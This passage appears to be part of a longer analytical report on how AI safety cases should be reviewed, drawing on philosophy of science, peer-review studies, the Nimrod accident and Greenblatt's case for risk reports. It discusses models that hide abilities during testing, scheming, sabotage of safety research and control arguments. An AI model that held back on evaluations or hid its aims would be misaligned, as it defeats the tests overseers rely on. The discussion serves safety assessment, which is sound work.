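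Popper proposed a different question: "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" He answered that people should criticise each other's theories and, if they can, their own. He thought self-criticism highly desirable but not indispensable, since other people may provide the criticism. In politics, he likewise wanted to ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule.

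Suppose a regulator asks the company how it knows its coding assistant cannot do the proxy tasks. The company can point to the log, then to studies showing that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, then to the assumption that the models in those studies resemble its own. Popper would instead have the company state its claim as a guess and help anyone who wanted to refute it.

This approach works better for rejecting arguments than for accepting them. Popper held that inconsistency shows falsity but coherence does not show truth, and he did not think that surviving tests made a theory probable. But a manager deciding on a launch needs some reason to rely on the argument that is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) explains that John Stuart Mill thought free critical discussion could assure people that their true beliefs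 were justified, and could improve beliefs as well as eliminate them. The idea that surviving criticism is a reason to trust an argument is therefore closer to Mill's view than to Popper's. It holds only if the critics were likely to find a flaw if there was one.

### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, tries to specify what makes criticism effective. She starts from the gap between data and the hypotheses that people use them to support. A background assumption has to connect the two, and the people who rely on it usually take it for granted without putting it into words. The 300 failures, for example, support the claim that the coding assistant is incapable only on the assumption that a capable model would have succeeded at least once. Criticism from several perspectives brings such assumptions into view so that people can examine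 them. Longino thinks that this requires a community that meets four conditions:

1. Venues: there are recognised places for criticism.
2. Uptake: people respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time as a result.
3. Public standards: critics and authors share aims, assumptions and rules of method that they can appeal to, and these are open to criticism too.
4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority: any perspective has an initial claim to a hearing, but a critic who fails to engage or to answer objections can lose that standing.

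The fourth condition lets a company take a critic's competence into account. If she misreads the company's log and ignores the correction, the company need not give her the same attention next time. But it can't dismiss her at the start because she has no doctorate or works for a rival. The second condition is probably the hardest for a company to meet. A company could open a comments page for its safety case and thank everyone who wrote in, but still fail the condition by never revising the case in response.

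Longino concedes that an assumption shared by everybody in a community escapes criticism even when the community meets all four conditions. The assumption may even grow stronger because it has persisted among people who criticise each other well. She therefore distinguishes two senses of justification. A claim is justified in the narrow sense if it survives scrutiny from every perspective within the community, and in the broad sense if it also survives scrutiny from perspectives outside it. If all the reviewers of AI safety arguments had trained at the same few companies and believed that fine-tuning always brings out hidden abilities, even their thorough review would justify the coding-assistant argument only in the narrow sense.

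### Publication, votes and endorsements

Open critical review requires more than publishing a safety case online. A company that does so makes criticism possible, but it may receive none, and nothing obliges it to answer any it does receive.

Voting, by contrast, counts how many people accept the conclusion. Suppose 40 of 50 reviewers accept the coding-assistant argument and the other ten ask what supports C3.2, the claim that the attempts drew out the model's full ability. The majority has no bearing on whether C3.2 is true, and a single good test could show that the ten were right to question it.

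An expert's endorsement tells readers what the expert concluded but gives them no reasons to examine. It can still be useful, since nobody can check everything, but experts can be wrong. Groups of experts may also simply endorse a view that the public expects them to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Solomon found that the consensus conferences called by the US National Institutes of Health tended to take place after researchers had already agreed, and served more to tell doctors, insurers and others about the agreement than to assess the evidence.

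### The argument for exposure

The argument for judging safety arguments by open criticism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety argument can follow every rule of a formal canon and still have a false premise.
2. In a new field, the worst errors are mostly in the premises and in what the author left out.
3. People who do not share the author's assumptions find such errors more readily than the author does.
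4. So a safety argument deserves trust only after such people have had a real opportunity to attack it and the author has answered them.

The first premise is hard to deny. A canon can require support for every premise, and the company found the gap at C3.2 by applying that rule. But the support consists of further claims, and at some point a person has to judge that a claim needs no further support. People who favour explicit rules because they make flaws easier to find can accept this. Critics have the same problem, because someone who claims that the model held back also relies on premises that may be false. The first premise therefore shows only that following a canon is not enough.

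The evidence for the second premise is mostly striking examples, such as the Castle Bravo test and the RHIC safety report. But Ord and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate such errors, and Greenwell and colleagues' review suggests that ordinary faults of reasoning are common too. The premise is plausible for AI, where little theory is settled, but far from proven.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a company could hire people with different assumptions to attack its argument in private. With open review, the company does not choose all its critics, and others can see whether it answered them. How much this helps depends on how often private reviewers miss something, or find something that the company would rather ignore.

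### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists had a similar dispute about software almost fifty years ago. Some hoped to make programs trustworthy by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) predicted that this would fail and argued that supporters of verification had misunderstood why people trust proofs in mathematics.

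Mathematicians rarely write out a proof as a complete chain of formal logic. A mathematician usually starts by explaining the proof to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague finds it believable, the mathematician circulates a draft, then submits it to referees and publishes it for a wider readership. Readers who believe the proof put it in their own words, generalise it, use it in their own work and connect it with other fields, and confidence in it grows as they do. Other mathematicians find the errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

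De Millo and colleagues did not claim that the process is infallible. They describe an American and a Japanese group that announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group produced another proof that agreed with the American result.

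De Millo and colleagues argued that a program verification can never go through such a process. It is shallow, yet runs to dozens of pages even for a tiny program. Nobody would explain one at a blackboard or read someone else's, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all. They thought that having a computer do the work would not solve the problem, and imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is formally correct, but not whether it is safe or what happens when it exceeds its limits. They feared that such a message would tempt engineers to remove safeguards, and saw an early sign of this in Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling errors, since errors "should not occur in verified programs".

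Two of their objections would hold even if people enjoyed reading verifications. One is that what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers. The other is that showing a program matches its specification is valuable only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when something fails, programmers revise one in light of the other. A company can do the same with a safety case. If it narrows its definition of "serious cyberattack" after seeing which attacks its model can help with, the evidence will fit the claim only because the company chose the claim to fit the evidence.

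Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied in the same journal that year. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credits the paper with excellent observations but objects that it contrasted a reasonable engineering approach that ignored verification entirely with an unrealistic view held only by verification's most naive supporters. He adds that it left out the obvious middle course, in which engineers prove what they can and test the rest.

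In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer objected that acceptance by a community does not make a proof valid. Kempe's proof was invalid throughout the eleven years it was accepted, and a valid proof is valid even if nobody has read it. Fetzer agreed that verification could not guarantee what a running program would do, but for a different reason. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience. Both points apply to safety arguments. Critics cannot make a safety argument valid, though they can give other people better reasons to think it is, and logic alone cannot show how a deployed model behaves.

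De Millo and colleagues were wrong about feasibility when they wrote that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for a real program. In 2009 an Australian team finished a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, and Xavier Leroy and others in France have verified most of the CompCert compiler. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Nobody has to read such a proof line by line, because a fairly small program checks each step and many people can examine that program. Verification has also developed its own social process, in which people reuse and improve each other's libraries of proofs.

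But the informal step is still a problem. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. These came from false assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly about how the verified parts connected with everything else. This supports the first two premises, at least for software. It also supports formal checking, since the errors were largely outside what the proofs covered.

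The complaint that nobody can read a verification applies less to safety cases, which are mostly written in ordinary language. It may still apply to very long ones, such as the 506-node case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Researchers can test critics by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers mention. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) did this with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and inserted nine major and five minor errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 29 to 33%, according to *Keep calm and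 carry on*. Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported in 1998 that reviewers for the same journal noticed about two of eight weaknesses in an altered paper.

Reviewers do no better at finding real errors than at finding planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

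These figures may make reviewing look worse than it is. A reviewer can reject a bad paper after finding one fatal flaw, without listing its other errors. But a safety case is more likely to be revised and resubmitted. If reviewers raise three objections and the company addresses only those, the other six errors remain at launch.

Training has not helped much. Schroter and colleagues gave some of their reviewers a workshop or a self-teaching package, which made only a slight difference to the number of errors they found. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring or feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that by the time researchers start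 to review, it may be too late to teach them.

Adding a reviewer with different knowledge seems to work better. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial in which manuscripts got an extra statistical reviewer, a suggestion to their clinical reviewers to use a reporting checklist, both, or neither. The statistical reviewer improved the manuscripts, while suggesting the checklist had no statistically significant effect. This is a single trial, and a suggestion is a weak way to apply rules, but it is one of the few direct comparisons between rules and critics.

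None of these trials tested open critical review, because the reviewers worked alone and outsiders could not join in or see the authors' replies. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of signed and anonymous reports. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* describes a randomised trial at the *BMJ* that found no significant difference in quality between the two. At the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, signed reports were 5.5% better, and a comparison of two other journals gave a similar figure. Making reviewers accountable may therefore help slightly, but we can infer little from this about review in which anyone may criticise.

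### AI systems as reviewers

A language model can review a paper for a few cents, so a company or its critics could easily run several reviews of the same safety case. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI reviewers. His first set of errors was too easy to find, so he made harder ones, often by deleting something a reader needs, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30.

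Combining different reviewers helped much more than repeating the same one. When Litvak ran the same general-purpose model three times, the repeat runs found nothing new, but different models together found 91 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, found only 57 errors alone but added more to the best model's total than any other system. This is a good reason to listen to critics who find fewer errors, if they find different ones.

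However, the systems missed some of the same errors. All 11 missed seven out of 100, whereas they would all have missed only about one in 6,500 if each had missed errors independently at the rates Litvak reports. All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. This is worrying for safety arguments because the most important error in the document may be the author's failure to write down a claim, as happened with C3.2.

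Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about seven for every planted error it found. The original papers had flaws of their own, so some of the remaining comments were probably right, but somebody would have to check them. Litvak also used a language model to decide which errors each review had caught, and checked only some of its decisions.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 12 AI reviewers caught errors and how often they raised false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the reviewers clean copies. Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%. The best reviewer on astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and a different reviewer did best on machine learning, finding 81%. Results varied widely by model. Three leading models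 given the same one-sentence instruction found 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the astrophysics errors.

In astrophysics, the hardest errors to find were misquoted sources. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, which always fetches the cited papers, found 47% of them, and no other reviewer found more than 27%. A critic who sees only the finished safety case would find it similarly hard to tell whether the company had misreported its test logs. Zubeldia and colleagues were testing their own product, and language models both planted the errors and judged the results, with a human check on only one paper.

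Other tests have produced lower scores. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 errors that undermine a paper's key claims, and GPT-5 identified 39.1% of them even though it could name ten suspect passages each time. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one logical error in each, and the best system found 27% of the errors. In some failures, the system noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. The studies used different models, papers and kinds of error, so their scores are not comparable with each other or with the *BMJ* reviewers' scores. Newer models may also do better.

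### Whether outsiders see more

Psychology offers some support for the third premise. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason in a lazy and biased way when they defend their own views, but are more demanding when they judge other people's. They cite experiments with a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about one in ten people solve it alone. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss the puzzle in groups, and about three quarters of the groups solved it.

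In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues asked people to write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems. They later showed some participants their own arguments as if other participants had written them. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones.

The card puzzle has a correct answer that most people recognise once somebody explains it, which is rarely true of a dispute about a safety argument. The 2016 result is also weaker than the third premise, because the critics had exactly the same assumptions as the authors. It shows the benefit of believing that someone else wrote the argument, which a close colleague could provide. Cobo and colleagues' statistical reviewer and Litvak's gains from combining different models are better evidence for the benefit of different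 assumptions.

Critics can also lose that benefit by talking to each other too soon. Kevin Zollman modelled a network of scientists who each learn from those they are connected to. Groups in which everyone heard from only two neighbours were the most likely to settle on the correct hypothesis, though they took longer. Groups in which everyone heard from everyone sometimes agreed on the wrong one and could not recover. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other modellers found the effect disappears in larger groups or when one hypothesis is clearly better. Zollman's result is a modest reason to have critics write down their objections before they read anyone else's.

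### Silence, stopping and loud critics

A published safety case may draw no objections because nobody has read it. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and add that most are ignored. A safety case for a dull internal tool could easily be ignored too.

The value of silence depends on how likely the critics were to find an error if there was one. Take the earlier figures for the coding assistant: a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, a 2% risk of a serious attack if it is, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 if it is sound. Assume that critics never object to a sound argument. Their silence then has this effect:

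| Who looked | Chance of finding an error | Chance that the argument is wrong after silence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 5% | 1 in 900 |
| One reviewer as good as the *BMJ* average | 29% | 3.6% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Three such reviewers, if independent | 64% | 1.9% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Reviewers as good as Litvak's 11 AI systems together | 93% | 0.4% | 1 in 5,800 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes reviewers would do as well on a safety case as on psychology papers. If the flaw is an omission of the kind that every system missed, the risk stays at 1 in 900 even when reviewers report nothing. A company that wants credit for surviving criticism should therefore say who reviewed its safety case, for how long and what they tried. It could also plant a few errors in a review copy to see how many the reviewers catch.

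Another objection is that criticism has no stopping rule, since a critic can always raise one more doubt, just as the author of a formal case can always list one more defeater. Longino partly answers this by arguing that a community need not abandon an assumption just because it is shown to lack firm support, unless it conflicts with accepted data or with the community's values, goals or other assumptions. Otherwise people need only acknowledge that it could be wrong and give up any excessive confidence in it. This keeps a single doubt from blocking a launch forever, but somebody still has to set a closing date, and any date is somewhat arbitrary. Kempe's critics needed eleven years, so approval has to be provisional and open to reversal if a good objection arrives late.

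Critics can also be loud and wrong. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield challenged the accepted view that the MMR vaccine was safe by claiming it was linked to autism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the debunking to 12 years later. Longino's fourth condition would let a community stop listening to a critic who does not answer objections, but the community first has to establish that the critic is not answering them, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Excluding every critic with a motive would still be a mistake, because on Solomon's account a scientific community can reach rational conclusions even when its members are biased, if the biases are suitably spread among them. A rival company that wants the coding assistant to fail may look harder for better scaffolding than a neutral auditor would. The greater practical danger may be volume, because a company that receives hundreds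 of weak objections can easily miss the one that matters, or claim to have missed it.

Longino's third condition, shared public standards, raises a different difficulty because such standards are themselves a kind of canon. A critic who complains that C3.2 has no evidence appeals to a rule that claims need support, and without that rule the company could just say that it disagrees. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement on standards that depend on context. If a whole community accepted that 300 failures prove inability, the coding-assistant argument could survive all of that community's criticism and still be wrong.

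Longino can reply that critics may attack the standards too, and that this is why she wants openness to people outside the community. But a formal canon can also be revised, so her position is closer to the formal approach than it first appears. The remaining disagreement is about who can force a change in the rules. In Longino's community, anyone who argues well enough can do so, whereas a working group controls the rules of GSN.

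## Arguing for safety or reporting risk

Before a reviewer sees a safety argument, its author has already decided what to look for and what to write down. A safety case requires its author to argue that the system is safe. Some engineers and AI researchers think this distorts the author's judgement, and that an author asked to report the risks would notice more of them. Their usual example is a British military aircraft.

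### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a compartment that the crew could not get to. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling in flight, in which case both the valve and the pipe were working as designed.

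The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had already written a safety case for the Nimrod. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, lists the safety case's errors about the compartment that burned.

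| According to the safety case | In fact |
|---|---|
| A system in the compartment would detect and suppress a fire | The compartment had no such system |
| Crews used the hot-air pipe only when starting the engines | They used it routinely throughout flights, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was partly in poor condition, and some pipes had none |
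| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

The authors also overlooked the danger from the valve, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it and run back into the fuselage. People who flew or maintained the aircraft could probably have corrected most of these errors. But Haddon-Cave, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), recalls that none of the operators at the Nimrod's home base took part in the work, and very few knew the safety case existed.

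Three organisations could have caught the errors. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe. BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone, Haddon-Cave writes in the inquiry's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then graded H73 as "tolerable". Its leader later said that the team had rated an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and that a higher rating would have led to further action, Army Technology reported.

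Haddon-Cave thought that the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, had fatally undermined the whole process. Nearly everyone involved shared this assumption, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was real evidence, but much of it came from years when this kind of fire was less likely, before the manufacturer added the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and the RAF began using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s.

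The accident gives some support to the view that arguing for safety corrupts judgement. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen general shortcomings of military safety cases. One is that they become "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which authors argue that an aircraft is safe without examining why it might not be. Another is that authors tend to give the answer the customer wants. But the other ten, such as excessive length, obscure language and a lack of input from operators, could spoil a risk report just as easily. BAE Systems' own reports also listed H73 as open, but the people who approved the aircraft hadn't read this information.

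### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem with safety cases is the task of arguing that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls her probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people can always find some argument and some evidence for this, whether or not the system is safe. When their goal is to argue for safety, they look for supporting evidence and interpret what they find in its favour, which is confirmation bias. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "paperwork culture" in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make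 it safe.

Suppose that in 12 of the 300 attempts, the coding assistant completed every step of the attack except the last. A team arguing for safety can correctly count these as failed attacks and move on. A team looking for danger would probably give the model more time or have a person do the last step, which would produce evidence that the first team never collects.

Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try instead to show that the system is unsafe, so that their bias would lead them towards hazards. If they search hard and find nothing, somebody still has to argue that the search was good enough to justify using the system. They may also find many problems in a system that is safe enough to use. A contributor to a system safety mailing list points out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that a system often turns out to be acceptably safe even when the argument for its safety is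 full of holes.

Some of Leveson's evidence is weak. She says the Nimrod investigation found the use of safety cases primarily responsible, but Haddon-Cave names the safety case as one of seven factors over three decades. He also calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* discusses her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Drilling at sea may be more dangerous than other work under any system of regulation, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety cases.

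The point about bias is harder to dismiss. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that authors write them only at the end of development, but they say the criticism about confirmation bias deserves consideration. In another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer reports no sign of systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, compared with those in civil aerospace. The engineer knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This is one person's experience, and it concerns the people who assess arguments, whereas Leveson worries mainly about the people who write them.

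### Greenblatt's argument for risk reports

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument about AI companies in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He wants companies to publish the evidence that bears on catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and gaps in what anyone knows. The report wouldn't have to state how large the risk is. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

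1. Companies are unlikely to write safety cases that hold up against the most serious risks.
2. Researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe will reason worse about it.
3. A company that cannot make a good safety case will very likely go ahead anyway.
4. People disagree widely about the risks, so readers need the evidence more than the company's conclusion.
5. So companies should mainly publish risk reports, not safety cases.

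The second and third premises reinforce each other. If a company is going to launch whatever happens, the safety case cannot affect the decision, but it can still affect the company's reputation. This puts pressure on the people writing it to make the company look good.

The conclusion also depends on people reasoning better when they write risk reports. Greenblatt claims only a modest improvement and accepts that a company could still press its staff to play down their concerns. A sceptic could add that the same employees would write both documents, for the same managers, and that a new title does not change what they gain from a launch. But the title does change what the document must include to be complete. A risk report that omits the 12 near misses is incomplete, whereas the author of a loosely written safety case could leave them out because the argument doesn't need them. The difference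 is smaller under a strict standard such as Assurance 2.0, which would require the author to record the near misses as a defeater.

### Why strong safety cases may come too late

Greenblatt has defended the first and third premises separately, in an argument about what he calls high-assurance safety cases. These are thorough, auditable arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He suggests a rough threshold of less than 0.25% total risk over the company's lifetime. If, within four years, companies build AI that could replace virtually everyone who does intellectual work, he puts the chance that they succeed in making such a case at less than 20%.

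One obstacle is that the company would have to protect its model from theft by the best state hackers, which Greenblatt doubts any company could do in four years. Another is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while it waits for a chance to act on them. Even if all the research turned out well, which he thinks is about 15% likely, he would put the chance of scheming at around 3%.

To lower the estimated risk of disaster from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12 (Greenblatt says 13), which would move the odds against disaster from about 32:1 to 399:1. A control argument could provide this evidence, but Greenblatt gives a 40% chance that no such argument could reduce the risk tenfold without imposing a burden the company couldn't bear.

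Greenblatt thinks that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems could speed up the research by adding the equivalent of six years of work. Five of those years would come from very capable systems, and someone would first have to show that these systems were not sabotaging the research.

He also distinguishes between a model being safe and a company being able to show that it is. A model might have an 80% chance of being harmless, but the company might have no way to tell whether it is. The safety case would then fail even if the model was harmless.

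These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on the threshold. Greenblatt thinks a case for a risk below 5% would be more feasible, though security would probably still be a problem. His argument does not apply to narrower claims, such as the one about the coding assistant. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, thinks companies can already give high assurance against some misuse, including help with chemical and biological weapons. But he too doubts that they could give high assurance for vastly superhuman AI within five years.

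On the third premise, Greenblatt argues that a company would need to stop for many years to build a high-assurance case, and by then it could no longer compete. He doubts that companies would stop even if they put the existential risk from their own work at 5% a year, though he thinks some would at more than 50%. A delay of a few weeks to fix a problem would not count against this prediction, and Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to stop is consistent with it. Greenblatt also would often not want a notably responsible company to stop, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks that others create.

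The premise also depends on no outsider being able to make the company stop. When Greenblatt wrote, he thought strong government action was unlikely in the near term. If a government adopted binding rules like those Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed, a failed safety case could have consequences the company did not choose.

### What authors learn by arguing for safety

Clymer's own experience counts against the second premise. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers, and gives the example of a flaw that is too rare to show up in tests but would still appear in use. If a model turns hostile once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing this, but it would happen about ten times in ten million conversations in use. Clymer imagines that one hostile copy of the model might then persuade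 the others with the argument that had convinced it.

Clymer says he came to this problem by thinking about how to make a comprehensive safety case. To claim that a model is safe throughout its use, an author must ask what the tests leave out. He concluded that developers may need to run several different models, so that one flaw cannot spread to all of them, and he says few people are working on this. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, saw a similar benefit for those who make safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority quotes his description of safety cases as "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

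The example shows that arguing for safety can lead someone to notice a new danger. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Clymer was doing research, not preparing a product for launch. A team with a launch date might see the same gap and look for a reason to ignore it.

Clymer nonetheless prefers risk reports for now, because safety cases take more work and restrict development more, and because he thinks American policymakers associate them with slow European regulation. He wants policy to focus on transparency, with companies reporting the risks they observe instead of trying to convince everyone that their systems are safe. He and Greenblatt therefore agree on what companies should publish, although they disagree about how writing a safety case affects its author.

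Feakins and colleagues also defend safety cases by arguing that "paper safety" results from doing them badly. Greenblatt wants developers to collect evidence instead, but they think the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think his complaint is fair for much of the work on AI safety cases, because that work often starts when the model is finished. The Nimrod safety case also started late. Tim Kelly, whose review procedure appears in the GSN standard, calls the usual result of starting late an "apologetic safety case", in which the author explains why it is acceptable that something does not quite work as intended.

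This defence is less convincing because the bad practice is not rare. Haddon-Cave found it across military safety cases, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints. If people under pressure from budgets and deadlines tend to misuse a method, anyone deciding whether to require it has to plan for that. But most of the complaints are about length, outsourcing and shallow audits, and risk reports could have the same problems.

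### The burden of proof

The best reply to Greenblatt's argument, which he states himself, is that a developer should have to show that its system is safe, and should not go ahead if it can't. On this view, critics who asked only for a report of the evidence would be telling companies that they do not need a good reason to proceed.

This matters most when there is little evidence either way. Suppose nobody has tested whether the coding assistant was holding back. The company cannot show that the assistant is safe, and its critics cannot show that it is dangerous. The first statement suggests that the launch should wait and the second that it can go ahead, so people will draw different conclusions depending on which one they hear.

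The burden of proof also affects what evidence people collect. Suppose the company could run a fine-tuning test that might reveal a hidden ability. If it cannot launch without a complete safety case, it has a reason to run the test, which could fill the gap at C3.2. If critics have to prove danger, the company gains little from a good result and could lose a lot from a bad one, so it may prefer not to run the test.

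Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs to developers and that people should object when a company cannot meet it. But he expects that in practice companies would respond to the requirement with bad safety cases, and he doubts that anyone would take strong action because "that safety case was poorly done". He also thinks that employees told to argue for safety will be less likely to look for evidence of risk, though the fine-tuning example suggests the opposite.

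Which of these effects is stronger depends largely on whether somebody can stop the launch. A regulator or a manager with a veto can block it when evidence is missing. If nobody has that power, the company can write something weak about C3.2 and launch anyway, and a candid account of the near misses would be more useful to outsiders than a confident argument. Greenblatt's case for risk reports is therefore much stronger for voluntary publication by companies that answer only to themselves than for a licensing system.

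Greenblatt also finds it unclear whether any AI company can demonstrate safety even now, because outsiders know little about how companies train their models, and companies may have secret models that are more capable than the public ones. If every company fails the standard every year, the public learns little from another failure about whether the danger has grown. That is a reason to publish the evidence as well, but developers still bear the burden of demonstrating safety. Greenblatt would perhaps save the loudest campaigning for when risks are high or the evidence of danger is compelling, but that could be too late if a risk develops quickly.

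### Putting both sides before the reader

A company can include a safety case in a risk report, along with criticism of it. Greenblatt thinks this is plausibly worth doing, as long as the safety case is not the main focus. He also wants companies to say so when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. A report on the coding assistant could present the argument for C0, note that C3.2 has no support, describe the 12 near misses, and state that the company cannot currently complete its case. Readers would get the evidence, and the company would still have to admit that it had not met the burden of proof. Anthropic's Risk Reports already contain something close to a safety case. However, a company that writes both the argument and the criticism may be too lenient with itself.

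A smaller change is to reword the top-level claim. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and to say where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave shared their concern. An author who argues that the risks are controlled has to name them first, but can still miss risks nobody has thought of.

Clymer and colleagues propose a greater change, in which opponents would write a separate "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them.

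The two groups seem to use one name for different documents. The "Risk Case" that Haddon-Cave recommended is a shorter, renamed safety case, which the armed services and their regulator write themselves. He defined it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). Its author still argues that the risk is acceptable, and no opponent is involved.

The fate of his proposal is not entirely clear. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. But the Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "safety case" and essentially the definition he wanted to replace. This supports Feakins and colleagues on the name and definition, but it is not evidence that anyone tried a case written by opponents and found that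 it failed.

Such a case would have its own problems. Opponents can exaggerate, and their bias would lead them to overrate danger. They may also know too little about the system to argue well. If evaluators treat the two documents as a contest, the company could win because its opponents failed to prove danger, without having shown that its model is safe. The counter-case avoids this last problem, because its author only has to argue that the safety case does not justify the decision.

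The choice of author involves a similar trade-off. Greenblatt would ideally have independent outsiders write the risk report, because they have less reason to protect the company. Haddon-Cave wanted insiders to write the safety cases for military aircraft, because outside consultants had written long documents about aircraft they might never have seen. Greenblatt proposes placing the outsiders inside the company with the same access as employees. They would know more than the Nimrod consultants did, although employees might be less willing to speak openly in front of them.

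### Testing whether the task matters

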